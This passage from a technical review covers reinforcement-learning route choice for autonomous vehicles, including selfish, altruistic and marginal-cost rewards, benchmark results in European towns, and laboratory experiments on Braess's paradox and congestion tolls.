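The training records fit this explanation. Each AV uses a neural network to predict the reward it will get on each route. The altruistic AVs' predictions became steadily more accurate, yet their rewards improved less steadily than those of any other group. This can happen if the average barely depends on the AV's own route, since a network can then predict the average well without distinguishing better routes from worse ones. The altruistic AVs also spread over less favourable routes more than the selfish ones did, as one would expect if training gave them only weak guidance on which route to take.

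In theory, altruists can raise total travel time even when they judge every route correctly, because selfish drivers fill the roads that altruists leave. The totals from Csömör do not rule out that this also happened there. However, the human drivers could not react during the first 3,000 days of training, so AVs that understood their own effect on average travel time could have lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that this reward is hard to learn from, but it is little evidence of what competent altruistic AVs would do. A clearer test would use rewards based on each AV's own effect on others, such as the marginal-cost rewards in the next section.

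The malicious AVs, which had a similarly diluted reward, did harm human drivers. They used the longest route more, which has priority at a junction near the destination, so cars on it can hold up traffic from the other routes. However, they lengthened their own trips far more than anyone else's.

### When ten vehicles learn at once

Selfish AVs can also fail to learn, even on a small network. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 drivers with two routes. Drivers on the shorter route have to give way where the two meet. If all 22 take the shorter route, nobody waits and the average trip lasts 53.1 seconds. If all take the longer route, the average is 65.9 seconds, but a driver who switched alone would have to give way to the others. Both patterns are therefore user equilibria, and the second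 is 24% slower.

When the researchers replaced one human driver with an AV, every algorithm they tried quickly learned to take the route that most drivers took. They then replaced ten drivers and rewarded each AV for its own travel time. With two routes and ten AVs, there are only 1,024 possible combinations of choices, and in the better equilibrium every AV stays on the short route. But five of the seven algorithms had not found this solution after 8,000 days, or about 22 years of daily trips. Some algorithms had difficulty with as few as three to five AVs.

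The value of a route to each AV changes from day to day, depending on how many other AVs are experimenting. For example, an AV that tries the longer route can delay those on the shorter one, making the shorter route look worse to them than it would if every AV kept to its usual route.

Two algorithms succeeded, IPPO and MAPPO, which both change a vehicle's routing policy in small steps. IPPO trains each vehicle separately, while MAPPO uses information from all of them during training. Both took thousands of simulated days to settle on the short route. Averaged over ten runs, trips then took 57.4 seconds with IPPO and 54.0 with MAPPO, still longer than the 53.1 seconds before the AVs arrived. With the other five algorithms, the average was between 67 and 72 seconds, worse than the bad equilibrium.

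If all this learning took place on real streets, it would delay the human drivers. Over the whole experiment, the average human driver lost about 12 hours with MAPPO, 13 with IPPO and 33 to 36 with the other algorithms. A loss of 36 hours is about 15 seconds per trip.

In the runs that began with everyone on the slower route, IPPO and MAPPO settled after only about 1,000 days, but on the slower route. Psarou and colleagues count this as finding the best policy. It is the best policy for a single selfish vehicle, but when all ten learners followed it, traffic stayed in the worse equilibrium.

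Having one controller learn for all ten AVs sometimes sped up training, but it required collecting all their destinations. Its effect on travel times is hard to judge because one set of centrally controlled runs averaged 39.5 seconds, well below the 53.1 seconds that the researchers give as the optimum, and they do not explain how this is possible.

### The URB benchmark

*URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) provides the Urban Routing Benchmark, which researchers can use to compare routing algorithms on 29 real street networks with realistic trips. The first results cover Saint-Arnoult (222 drivers) and Provins (523) in France, and Ingolstadt (1,035) in Germany. Drivers choose among four routes. After 200 days, AVs replace 40% of them and then train for 6,000 days.

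Two of the four algorithms, IPPO and independent Q-learning (IQL), train each AV separately with a selfish reward. The other two, MAPPO and QMIX, train the AVs together with a reward based on the group's average travel time, which amounts to the fleet objective. QMIX combines the AVs' separate estimates of how good each route is into one estimate for the whole group. The table gives the AVs' average travel time in minutes, from the best of three runs.

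| How the AVs choose routes | Reward | Saint-Arnoult | Provins | Ingolstadt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers, before any AVs | – | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| IQL | Selfish | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| IPPO | Selfish | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| MAPPO | Fleet | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
| QMIX | Fleet | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |
| Route that is quickest on empty roads | None | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| Random route | None | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |

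Only QMIX beat the all-human average, and only in Saint-Arnoult, the smallest network, in two runs out of three. In Provins, QMIX did worse than choosing at random. Training it for 20,000 days did not help much. In all three places, the AVs would have done better without learning, by always taking the route that is quickest on empty roads.

Such a crude rule beat the human drivers in both French towns, which suggests that these drivers had not found the best routes either. In this model, a person always takes the route with the lowest expected time and updates the expectation only for the route just driven. Expectations start at the travel times on empty roads, so on the first day everybody takes the route that would be quickest without traffic, and many meet a jam. Drivers who give up on a route remember the jam and return only when their other options look worse, even if the route has been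 clear for months.

These results don't show whether the selfish reward or the fleet reward works better, because the reward changes together with the algorithm. QMIX did better than IPPO in Saint-Arnoult and Ingolstadt but worse in Provins, and either the reward or the learning method could explain these differences. Running IPPO and MAPPO with both rewards would have separated the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm.

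Akman and colleagues also replaced every driver in Saint-Arnoult with an AV. The group's average was then the average for all drivers, so MAPPO and QMIX had the altruistic objective. Both still produced longer trips than the human drivers had, as did the two selfish algorithms. Trips under the empty-road rule averaged 3.09 minutes, slightly shorter than the human drivers' 3.15.

According to the researchers, human drivers' travel times rose in every case with 40% AVs. In Saint-Arnoult, the remaining human drivers averaged about 3.25 minutes, compared with 3.15 minutes for all drivers before. But the human average was almost the same when the AVs chose routes at random, and in Ingolstadt it stayed close to the earlier 4.21 minutes. These comparisons partly depend on which drivers became AVs, because the earlier averages include everyone. A fairer measure compares each human driver with that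 driver's own earlier average. By this measure, human drivers lost time during training in all three places, from about 0.1 minutes per trip in Saint-Arnoult to between 0.7 and 1.2 minutes in Ingolstadt.

Three runs are few for algorithms this erratic, and picking the best of the three overstates their performance. Computing time limited the number of runs, since a single run of QMIX in Ingolstadt took about 150 hours.

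### Selfish vehicles that do learn

In October 2026, Psarou and colleagues reported more successful selfish AVs on two of the same networks. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm that makes a route more likely after a good trip, and trained each AV separately for 10,000 days. In Ingolstadt with 40% AVs, travel times fell by 3.74% for AVs and rose by 1.66% for human drivers, while total travel time fell by 0.50%. On a four-minute trip, an AV would save about nine seconds and a human driver would lose about four.

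The finding that AVs gain and human drivers lose is fairly reliable, because it held in both Ingolstadt and Provins at every AV share tested. The drop in total travel time is less certain, because its standard deviation across the three runs was 0.41 percentage points.

The improvement over URB may owe more to differences in the experimental setup than to the algorithm. These AVs trained for longer, and they received an estimate of each route's current travel time, whereas AVs in URB saw only which routes earlier vehicles had chosen. The human drivers also differed from URB's. They chose routes with some randomness, as in Csömör, so they may have been easier to beat.

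Selfish AVs had similar effects in Csömör and Ingolstadt. They cut their own travel times by about 4%, lengthened those of human drivers by no more than 1% to 2%, and reduced total travel time by at most 1%. Small fleets in the two-route model by Jamróz and colleagues also gained by taking quick routes that imperfect human drivers had left underused.

That advantage should shrink as more AVs crowd onto the same routes. In a small demonstration on a Manhattan street network, Akman and colleagues found that AVs arrived earlier than human drivers under every reward tested, but by less when AVs made up 20% of traffic than when they made up 12.5%. The same paper shows that results from a small test may not hold in a larger one. IQL was the best algorithm for selfish AVs in Ingolstadt when 20 of 100 drivers became AVs, but it was hardly better than chance in URB, with about 400 AVs among 1,035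 drivers.

### Human drivers who cannot react

Most of these experiments keep the human drivers' habits fixed while the AVs learn. This is meant to imitate a company that trains its AVs in a simulator before deploying them, and it also gives the AVs a steadier environment to learn in. But the theory is about how AVs and human drivers respond to each other, and fixed habits remove the human response. Human drivers in these simulations cannot leave a road that selfish AVs have filled, so the results may overstate how much selfish AVs harm them.

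For altruistic AVs, the error can go the other way and make an altruistic reward look safer than it is. Altruism backfires on Brown and Marden's network only because selfish drivers react to it, and a simulation that keeps those drivers' routes fixed leaves out that reaction.

The two experiments that let human drivers react had different results. In the final 2,000 days of the Csömör simulation, the selfish AVs kept their advantage while human drivers adapted. On the two-route network, Psarou and colleagues gave each human driver a 10% chance of switching routes. Traffic with IPPO and MAPPO then drifted from the better equilibrium towards the worse one, and the average trip took 70 to 72 seconds. The random switching itself may have caused some of that delay, but the researchers report no run with switching drivers and without AVs that would test this.

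Who gains also depends on how fast people adapt. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated selfish commuters from two neighbourhoods, one of which learns faster than the other. They used a version of Braess's network and a simplified Amsterdam metro. When a new link opened, the faster learners took more of the benefit, even where the link made travel more efficient overall. They also define a "price of learning", a version of the price of anarchy for traffic that has not settled yet, as total travel time on a given day of learning divided by total travel time at the system optimum.

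### Selfish learners who do better than the equilibrium

Some selfish learners never settle on fixed routes, and this can benefit them. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) studies vehicles on Braess's network with the link. Each vehicle keeps an estimate of every route's travel time, usually takes the route with the lowest estimate, and occasionally picks one at random.

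If the vehicles put a lot of weight on their latest trip, traffic cycles. Many vehicles leave the link at about the same time, which brings travel times close to the optimum. They then gradually return until all trips are slow again. The average travel time over the cycle is lower than at the equilibrium, even though every vehicle is selfish. The vehicles settle at the equilibrium instead if they learn more slowly from their own trips and more quickly about the routes they did not take.

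A company could not rely on this benefit, because a single vehicle does better if it learns from its own trips more slowly than the others do. Carissimo and colleagues therefore let each designer choose the learning speed that was best for their own vehicle. These selfish choices left little or none of the saving that the learning process had produced by accident.

In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), similar vehicles gradually stop experimenting, so traffic has to settle. Without guidance, they end up somewhere between the equilibrium and the optimum. Both studies use only the simple Braess network and no human drivers, but they show that the equilibrium, on which the price of anarchy is based, does not always predict well how learning vehicles behave.

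### From towns to cities

Other vehicles add more noise to an agent's reward as networks grow, and one remedy is a more local reward. *Scalable and Reliable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Assignment* (2025) bases the reward only on traffic between the agent's own origin and destination. It measures how much longer that traffic takes than it would on the quickest route, and rewards the agent when this gap shrinks. This reward is less affected by traffic elsewhere in the network. However, the gap is zero at the user equilibrium, so the reward leads to selfish routing rather than to the lowest total travel time.

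The largest simulation replaces ordinary reinforcement learning with language models. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes CityNav, in which one model assigns each vehicle a sequence of districts to cross and others choose the streets within each district. The reward combines a vehicle's own efficiency with the average travel time in the districts along its route. CityNav controls a small share of the traffic in a SUMO model of New York City with about 430,000 junctions.

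On the Upper East Side alone, average trips were 22% shorter with the best earlier reinforcement learning method than with CityNav. Across Manhattan, CityNav's trips took about half as long as that method's. In the model of the whole city, none of the three earlier learning methods converged on a usable policy. CityNav completed 2,952 trips there, compared with 778 for the best conventional route-finding method.

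Zhou and colleagues also found that removing the system's training cut the number of completed trips to 1,883, and removing the division into districts cut it to 493. They did not test the system with the individual reward alone, so it is unclear whether the shared reward contributed to the result.

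## Simulations that add the delay a vehicle causes to its reward

If an AV's reward is everyone's average travel time, the reward barely shows whether the AV's own route helped. Researchers can avoid this problem by penalizing each AV for the delay that it alone causes. When every driver has such a reward and travel times follow simple formulas, simulated traffic comes close to the system optimum. In a detailed model of Ingolstadt where 40% of the vehicles are AVs, a small weight on other people's delay helps human drivers slightly. Larger weights increase total travel time, which theory does not predict.

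### Earlier experiments

In *Agent Reward Shaping for Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, Tumer and Agogino (2006) let simulated drivers learn when to leave in one set of experiments and which route to take in another. Drivers given difference rewards reached 93–96% of the best possible performance, while drivers who chose at random reached 62–64%. Drivers who all received the system's performance as their reward reached 63–68%, barely better than choosing at random. Drivers rewarded only for their own results reached 48–72%, sometimes worse than choosing at random.

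Tumer, Welch and Agogino (2008), in *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion*, studied the choice of departure time more closely, with 1,000 drivers and nine time slots that could each take 250 cars. Drivers with the shared reward again learned almost nothing. Drivers with a selfish reward improved for about 70 days, and then performance fell as too many crowded into the most popular slots. In another version, where every driver wanted to arrive in the same slot, drivers who counted the delay they caused were more punctual on average than drivers who cared only about their own punctuality. Tumer and colleagues add that their scheme does not stop a single driver from gaining by ignoring it.

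For routes, Grunitzki, Ramos and Bazzan found in *Individual versus Difference Rewards on Reinforcement Learning for Route Choice* (2014) that learners with the difference reward achieved a lower total travel time than learners with a selfish one. Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice*, compared both with a learned toll on 15 networks. In their scheme, each driver works out the marginal-cost toll from the trip's delay, as in delta-tolling, but only after the trip. Both the toll and the difference reward count other people's delay fully (β = 1). After 10,000 simulated days, average travel times were this far above the optimum:

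| Network | Selfish reward | Learned toll | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 9.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Sioux Falls | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Anaheim | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 3.9% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

The average probably overstates the benefit in a city, because 11 of the 15 networks are enlarged versions of Braess's network. On one of these, selfish learners ended 33% above the optimum. In the three models of real places, the learned toll saved about 1% to 2% of total travel time. Some of the remaining gap to the optimum probably comes from imperfect learning.

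A toll in money has to allow for drivers who value time differently. Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, adjust it for each driver. Suppose a driver gives weight η to money and 1 − η to travel time t, and causes others a delay d. The driver pays (d + ηt)/η, so the perceived cost is

(1 − η) · t + η · (d + ηt)/η = t + d

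This is the marginal cost for any value of η. However, the authority has to ask drivers for their η and penalise those whose behaviour does not match their answers.

All of these route experiments use formulas for travel times, and every driver learns with the same kind of reward. The newer simulations model cars queuing at junctions instead of using these formulas, and their drivers, most of whom are human, do not all learn with the same kind of reward.

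### Rerunning the day without one vehicle

Without a travel-time function, there is no slope from which to calculate the delay a vehicle causes. Psarou and colleagues measure it in the traffic simulator SUMO instead:

1. Simulate a day with all vehicles and record everyone's route and travel time.
2. Remove one AV and simulate the day again, with every other vehicle leaving at the same time and taking the same route as before.
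3. Subtract each remaining vehicle's travel time in the rerun from its time in the original day, and add up the differences. The sum is the AV's marginal cost, not counting its own travel time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other AV.
5. Give each AV its reward and let it update its choice of route.

If Tᵢ is the AV's own travel time and mᵢ the delay it causes others, the reward is

−(Tᵢ + β · mᵢ)

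At β = 1, this equals the difference reward for total travel time. Unlike the formulas for steady traffic, the rerun also includes delays that the AV causes to vehicles leaving later the same day, for instance by lengthening a queue.

*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the two-route network in the previous section, in which an AV on the shorter route has to give way to traffic from the longer one. This AV's trip would be 21 seconds shorter without one of the AVs on the longer route, and 9.6 seconds shorter without another. The second of these sets off after the AV it delays, so a method that counted only delays to later traffic would miss its effect.

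### Faster learning on two routes

The 2025 study used this network to test whether the social term helps AVs learn. As before, ten of the 22 drivers become AVs, and everyone is best off if all of them take the shorter route. The twelve human drivers always do. The researchers tried two versions of the social term, one that counts the delay to other AVs only and one that counts the delay to everyone. Weighted by the number of AVs and human drivers, the average trips after training lasted this many seconds:

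| Learning algorithm | Selfish | Counts delay to other AVs | Counts delay to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.4 | 54.5 | 54.2 |
| MAPPO | 63.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| IDQN | 67.5 | 53.6 | 55.1 |

The best possible average is 53.1 seconds. UCB, the simplest of the three algorithms, keeps a score for each route and adds a bonus to routes it has rarely tried. In the fastest cases, AVs with the social term came close to the best pattern after about 100 days. Selfish AVs with MAPPO had also found the best pattern in an earlier experiment, but only after thousands of days. The results were similar when the simulator added random variation to travel times.

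The likely reason is that the social term widens the gap in reward between the two routes. An AV that tries the longer route loses a little time and delays cars on the shorter one. A selfish AV's reward includes only its own small loss, which can easily be hidden by the effects of other AVs trying different routes. The social term adds a penalty for the delay to the other cars.

This makes the network an easy test, since selfish, fleet and altruistic AVs should all take the same route. The results show that the social term can speed up learning, but not what happens when AVs must accept longer trips to reduce delay for others.

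The weights in this study are also hard to compare with β elsewhere. Psarou and colleagues apply the hyperbolic tangent, which never exceeds 1, to each delay before adding them up. If the delays are in seconds, 9.6 and 21 seconds both become almost exactly 1, so the sum is roughly the number of vehicles the AV held up. They then give this sum a weight of 200. Holding up one car for a few seconds would therefore lower the AV's reward as much as adding 200 seconds to its own trip, which takes only about a minute.

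### Does the social term leave equilibria unchanged?

Psarou and colleagues claim that their reward speeds up learning without altering the equilibria. To check the equilibria on the two-route network, they went through all 1,024 combinations of the ten AVs' choices and looked for those in which no AV could improve its reward by switching alone. They found only one, with every AV on the shorter route, and it was the same for selfish AVs and for every positive weight they tried up to 100.

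They also give a proof, which they say extends easily to bigger networks. It starts from the fact that subtracting the result of the rerun cannot change how an AV ranks its routes. But the social term also contains the others' travel times with the AV present, which do depend on its route. The proof therefore assumes "aligned externality", meaning that whenever switching routes saves the AV time, it also saves the others time.

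This assumption fails on Pigou's roads. With 80% of the traffic on the narrow road, a driver who switches to the long road loses 12 minutes and saves the others a total of 48. A selfish driver stays, but a driver who gives the others' delay a weight above 1/4 switches. The equilibrium therefore moves as β rises. A reward can reduce the congestion only by changing this equilibrium.

Where private and social gains conflict, the proof still guarantees that an equilibrium persists up to some maximum weight β. Nobody switches if every possible switch would delay the driver by more than β times the time it would save the others. A sufficiently small β may therefore leave every driver's choice unchanged.

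Potential-based reward shaping adds a term to a reward in a way that provably preserves equilibria. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues discuss it alongside difference rewards in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. The guarantee does not cover the marginal-cost term, whose value depends on the route the AV picks.

### Ten AVs in Saint-Arnoult

The 2025 study also includes a small experiment on the streets of Saint-Arnoult, where the selfish and system-wide optima differ. Ten of the 111 drivers become AVs, choose among three routes, and learn for 300 days with UCB and a weight of 0.3. The table gives total travel times in seconds, with the standard deviation across repeated runs.

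| Reward | 10 AVs | All 111 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1,855.1 ± 2.6 | 27,493.9 ± 15.6 |
| Counts delay to other AVs | 1,851.3 ± 1.6 | 27,494.8 ± 3.0 |
| Counts delay to everyone | 1,847.9 ± 3.4 | 27,488.8 ± 0.7 |

When every vehicle's reward included the social term, total travel time fell by 5 seconds out of 27,494, or about 0.02%. With selfish rewards, the total varied by three times as much between runs, so the drop is not evidence of an improvement.

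The AVs' total travel time fell by about 7 seconds, a little more than the total for all traffic, so the human drivers' total rose by about 2 seconds. Nearly all of the AVs' gain came from one vehicle, whose trip fell from 400 to 393 seconds. Five others had shorter trips and four had longer ones. If the social term had worked as intended, one would expect human drivers to benefit first. It seems more likely that the term helped a few AVs find quicker routes, or that the differences are mostly chance.

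### Ingolstadt and Provins

The 2026 study by Psarou and colleagues is a much better test. It drops the hyperbolic tangent, so each minute of delay counts in full, and uses far more AVs on two networks where selfish AVs had lengthened human drivers' trips. In Ingolstadt, 414 of 1,035 vehicles are AVs. The figures below are the percentage of travel time saved compared with traffic before any AVs arrived, so a negative number means longer trips. The last row is calculated from the study's rounded changes.

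| Weight β | Human drivers | AVs | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | −1.66 ± 0.19 | +3.74 ± 0.75 | +0.50 ± 0.41 |
| 0.1 | −1.06 ± 0.17 | +3.79 ± 0.71 | +0.88 ± 0.39 |
| 0.2 | about −1.0 | about +2.5 | about +0.4 |

A weight of 0.1 reduces the time human drivers lose by more than a third, from about 4.2 seconds to 2.7 on a typical trip of a little over four minutes. The average time saved across all vehicles rises from 1.3 seconds to 2.2, and almost all of the extra saving goes to human drivers.

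Psarou and colleagues stress that the AVs also become better off. But the AVs' average gain rises by only 0.05 percentage points, or about a tenth of a second per trip, which is far smaller than the variation between runs. It is safer to conclude that the AVs gave up nothing measurable. This is still a useful result, because on Pigou's roads a vehicle that makes room for others gains nothing for itself.

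With only three runs, the evidence is strongest for human drivers, whose improvement of 0.60 points is about three times the standard deviation. The improvement for all traffic, 0.38 points, is about one standard deviation. It may be more reliable than this suggests, because the spread is almost the same under both rewards. This could mean that conditions in some runs let AVs gain more under either reward. Comparing the two rewards run by run would remove such differences. The same pattern appeared in Provins and at the other AV shares tested.

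At a weight of 0.2, human drivers gain another 0.1 points but the AVs lose 1.3, which returns total travel time to about its level with selfish AVs. At 0.5, human drivers do better still, while the AVs and traffic as a whole do worse. In Provins, the weight can be higher before total travel time gets worse, but it does get worse at β = 1.

### Why more weight on others made traffic worse

In theory, total travel time should keep falling as β rises to 1. For example, if every vehicle on Pigou's roads has the same β, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the average trip from 55 minutes to 51.7. Theory allows for exceptions in mixed traffic, because selfish human drivers may fill the roads that altruists leave. That cannot have happened here, because the human drivers' habits stayed fixed while the AVs were trained and tested.

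For the same reason, the result does not confirm Hill and Brown's advice to give AVs a weight between 0.2 and 0.3. They calculated that range to guard against the reactions of human drivers. The similarity between their range and the best weights in the simulations is probably a coincidence.

An AV with a weight of 0.2 should accept an extra minute of travel only if this saves the others more than five minutes. Such choices should reduce total travel time. It did not fall in Ingolstadt, so either the AVs misjudged the delay they caused, or the savings disappeared when many AVs acted on them at once.

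They could have misjudged it for several reasons, one of which is noise. Removing a car from a detailed simulation slightly changes the order in which vehicles reach junctions, and these changes can spread to vehicles far away. Suppose that removing one AV made each of the other 1,034 trips a second longer or shorter at random. The sum would then typically be off by about 32 seconds. This would add about 3 seconds of noise to the AV's reward at β = 0.1 and the full 32 seconds at β = 1, whereas a selfish AV's average gain is only about 9 seconds. REINFORCE, the algorithm in this study, learns directly from each day's reward and is sensitive to such noise. The hyperbolic tangent in the earlier study would have limited the influence of a few very large delays, but not of many small ones.

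The AVs also have less information about the delay they cause others than about their own delay. They receive an estimate of each route's current travel time, but not of the delay they would cause by taking it that day. A higher weight on the delay caused to others therefore makes an AV's reward depend more on a quantity it can estimate only as an average over past days.

A larger social term can also change how fast the AVs learn. REINFORCE adjusts a vehicle's route probabilities by an amount that grows with the reward, so a learning rate that suits travel times of a few minutes may be too high once the reward includes the summed delays of a thousand vehicles. Designers can correct this by rescaling the reward or tuning each weight separately.

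The other possibility is that the AVs learned well but settled into a poor pattern. At β = 1, no AV can improve its reward by switching routes alone when total travel time is at its minimum, but the same can be true of much worse patterns. For example, if total travel time would fall only if ten AVs left a congested junction together, none of them would gain by switching alone. This does not happen with smooth travel-time functions of the usual shape, but queues and right-of-way rules do not guarantee that shape.

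The experiments do not test these explanations separately. Ramos and colleagues show that full weight can work when everyone learns with it and travel times follow a formula, but their experiments differ from those in Ingolstadt in the algorithm, the travel times and the share of learners, so they do not identify the cause. After training, a researcher could run a check with fairly little computation by taking a single day and rerunning it 1,242 times, moving each of the 414 AVs to each of its three other routes in turn. If many AVs could improve their rewards on a typical day, the cause is poor learning. If hardly any could, they are stuck in a bad equilibrium. Training with a different algorithm, or averaging the measured delay over several reruns, would show how much the noise matters.

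Until someone does this, the fall in performance at higher weights is better evidence about these learning AVs than about altruistic routing in general. A designer who uses the same method would still have to choose the weight by testing, because how high it can go before performance falls differs between Ingolstadt and Provins.

### Rewarding only the AVs that matter most

Measuring the delay takes a lot of computation. With 414 AVs and 10,000 days of training, step 4 requires 4.14 million reruns in addition to the 10,000 ordinary simulations. The reruns are independent, so many computers can share them, but their number grows with every AV, and each rerun takes longer in a larger city.

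Psarou and colleagues therefore tried giving the social term only to the AVs whose choices affect traffic most, while the rest stayed selfish. To find these AVs, they simulated 800,000 different combinations of routes for all the vehicles in Ingolstadt. For each AV, they grouped the simulations by the route it took and calculated the average total travel time for each of its four routes. The AV's impact score is the standard deviation of these four averages. A high score means that total travel time varies a lot with the route that AV takes.

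The score is a rough guide. Total travel time includes the AV's own trip, so a vehicle with one very long alternative route can score highly without delaying anyone. Chance also makes the four averages differ slightly even for a vehicle that has no effect.

The next table compares the versions at β = 0.1. The changes are again percentages of travel time saved. For versions that needed the ranking, the last column includes the 800,000 simulations for it.

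| AVs with the social term | Human drivers | Those AVs | Selfish AVs | Everyone | Extra simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.66 | – | +3.74 | +0.50 | none |
| 10%, at random | −1.60 | +3.45 | +3.78 | +0.54 | 0.4 million |
| 10%, highest impact | −1.50 | −0.18 | +4.21 | +0.61 | 1.2 million |
| 40%, highest impact | −1.25 | +3.30 | +4.10 | +0.76 | 2.5 million |
| 50%, highest impact | −1.17 | +3.51 | +4.05 | +0.81 | 2.9 million |
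| All | −1.06 | +3.79 | – | +0.88 | 4.1 million |

Giving the delay term to only the top 40% of AVs, ranked by impact, keeps about two thirds of the benefit for human drivers and avoids about 40% of the extra simulations. Choosing AVs by impact seems to help, because the top 10% achieve more than a quarter of the full benefit, compared with a tenth for a random 10%. However, these two results differ by 0.1 percentage points, and the standard deviation across the three runs is almost twice that.

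The 10% with the highest impact spend 0.18% more time travelling than before they became AVs, while the selfish AVs around them save 4.21%. Psarou and colleagues take this as a sign that AVs that consider others may be worse off themselves. They may well be right, but the comparison is between different vehicles, and the 41 high-impact AVs may have unusual trips on which they would have gained little under any reward.

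The averages for all AVs give some support to this second explanation, since they are 3.78% in this version and 3.74% when every AV is selfish. If the social term had reduced the savings of those 41 AVs by four percentage points, the other 373 would have had to gain almost half a point each to keep the average unchanged. The random 10% give a fairer idea of how much the social term reduces a vehicle's own savings, because they should resemble the other AVs. They save 0.33 points less than the selfish ones, or a little under a second per trip, which is within the variation between runs. Reporting how the same 41 vehicles fare under the selfish reward would settle the question.

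If only a few vehicles lose time, an operator would have to explain to their passengers why the software treats them differently. Adding the delay term to every AV's reward avoids this problem in Ingolstadt, where the AVs as a group lose no time at β = 0.1, although some individual trips may still become longer.

Other methods reduce the computation without singling anyone out. In *Modeling Difference Rewards for Multiagent Learning*, Proper and Tumer train a model to predict the whole system's performance and use its predictions to calculate difference rewards quickly. They report significant improvements in two air traffic control problems. For AVs, such a model could learn from the ordinary daily simulations and estimate what would have happened without each vehicle. It would have to be very accurate, because one car has only a tiny effect on a city's total travel time.

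## Experiments with people on route choice and socially better routes

The theory assumes that selfish drivers reach the user equilibrium. In laboratory experiments, groups come close to this equilibrium on average, even on a network where it halves their earnings. Getting people to take a slower route for the common good is harder. In a Dutch field experiment, commuters took the slower route on about three in ten of the trips for which an app asked them to. An AV could follow such a request every time, but its passengers could still choose another car or service.

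### Braess's network in the laboratory

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, had students play a version of Braess's network for money in groups of 18. Each of the two routes had a narrow road, which cost a player ten points for every player on it, and a wide road, which always cost 210. In equilibrium, nine players take each route and each pays 90 + 210 = 300 points. Adding a free link between the routes lets players take both narrow roads. In the new equilibrium everyone does this, and each pays 180 + 180 = 360. Players received 420 points per round and kept what they did not spend on travel, so the link should halve their earnings from 120 points to 60.

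Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and three played in the opposite order. The order made no difference. Without the link, the players split evenly on average. With it, they gradually moved to the two narrow roads, and by the fortieth round every player in all six groups was using them.

Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game*, repeated the test with 144 students in Japan. In the control groups, the average trip cost 304 points without the link and 353 with it, close to the predicted 300 and 360. All 144 players earned less with the link.

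The players in Japan also said which network they would rather use. After 40 rounds without the link, 83 of the 144 wanted it, but only 10 did after 40 rounds with it. Almost all the players who kept choosing the link themselves would thus have preferred a rule that closed it to everybody. Such a rule is easy to support here because it benefits every player, but people might vote differently where the system optimum makes their own trip longer.

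Larger networks give similar results. Gisches and Rapoport (2012), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, tested 180 students on a network with four routes. Adding two free links creates two more routes and, in theory, raises the cost of a trip from 190 to 240. Each group of 18 played 60 rounds with the links and 60 without. In the last ten rounds with the links, between 15 and 16 players in a typical group used the two new routes, compared with the 18 that theory predicts.

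Half the groups saw everyone's choices after each round, while the others learned only about their own route. With the links open, players with less information earned 11% more, because they were slower to adopt the harmful routes.

In *The Braess Paradox and Coordination Failure in Directed Networks with Mixed Externalities*, Mark, Seale and colleagues studied a network where extra travellers can lower each other's costs as well as raise them. Adding a link raised the average cost of a trip by 37%. The paradox appeared whether players chose at the same time or one after another.

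### Fluctuations around the equilibrium

Route choices can vary a lot even when their average is close to the equilibrium. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran 12 sessions, in each of which 18 people chose between two roads 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2x units of time on the main road and 12 + 3x on the side road, where x is the number of drivers on that road. In equilibrium, 12 drivers take the main road and 6 the side road, and every trip takes 30 units. The players did not know these formulas, but the average number on the side road was 5.98 in the sessions where they learned only their own travel time and 6.06 in those where they also learned the other road's.

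The number of drivers on the side road never settled, however. Its standard deviation was between 1.5 and 1.9 drivers in every session, and slightly lower on average when players saw both travel times. Many players tended to leave a road after a bad trip. About one in seven tended to stay after a bad trip and leave after a good one, presumably because they expected a good trip to attract other drivers. Players who switched more often generally earned less.

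These fluctuations added more travel time than selfishness did. The system optimum has 11 drivers on the main road and 7 on the side road, which lowers total travel time only from 540 to 539. By the same formulas, the observed fluctuations add about 15 to the total, or just under 3%. In this game, AVs would therefore save far more time by reliably splitting 12 to 6 than they could by also routing altruistically.

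### A toll that works almost as predicted

Hartman (2012), in *A Route Choice Experiment with an Efficient Toll*, tested a marginal-cost toll on a network like Pigou's. In ten sessions, groups of 18 (17 in one case) chose between a highway that always took 20 minutes and a bridge that took 9 minutes plus one minute for each driver on it. They played 20 rounds without a toll and 20 with a bridge toll equivalent to 6 minutes of travel time.

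| | Drivers on the bridge | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No toll, predicted | 11 | 20 |
| No toll, observed | 10.9 | 20.2 |
| Toll, predicted | 5 | 18.3 |
| Toll, observed | 5.7 | 18.5 |

The toll achieved about 90% of the possible saving, even though some groups needed several rounds to adjust to it. But with the toll counted as 6 minutes of a driver's time, the average trip came to about 20.4 minutes, slightly more than before, so the players did not benefit. As in the theory, drivers gain only if they get the toll revenue back.

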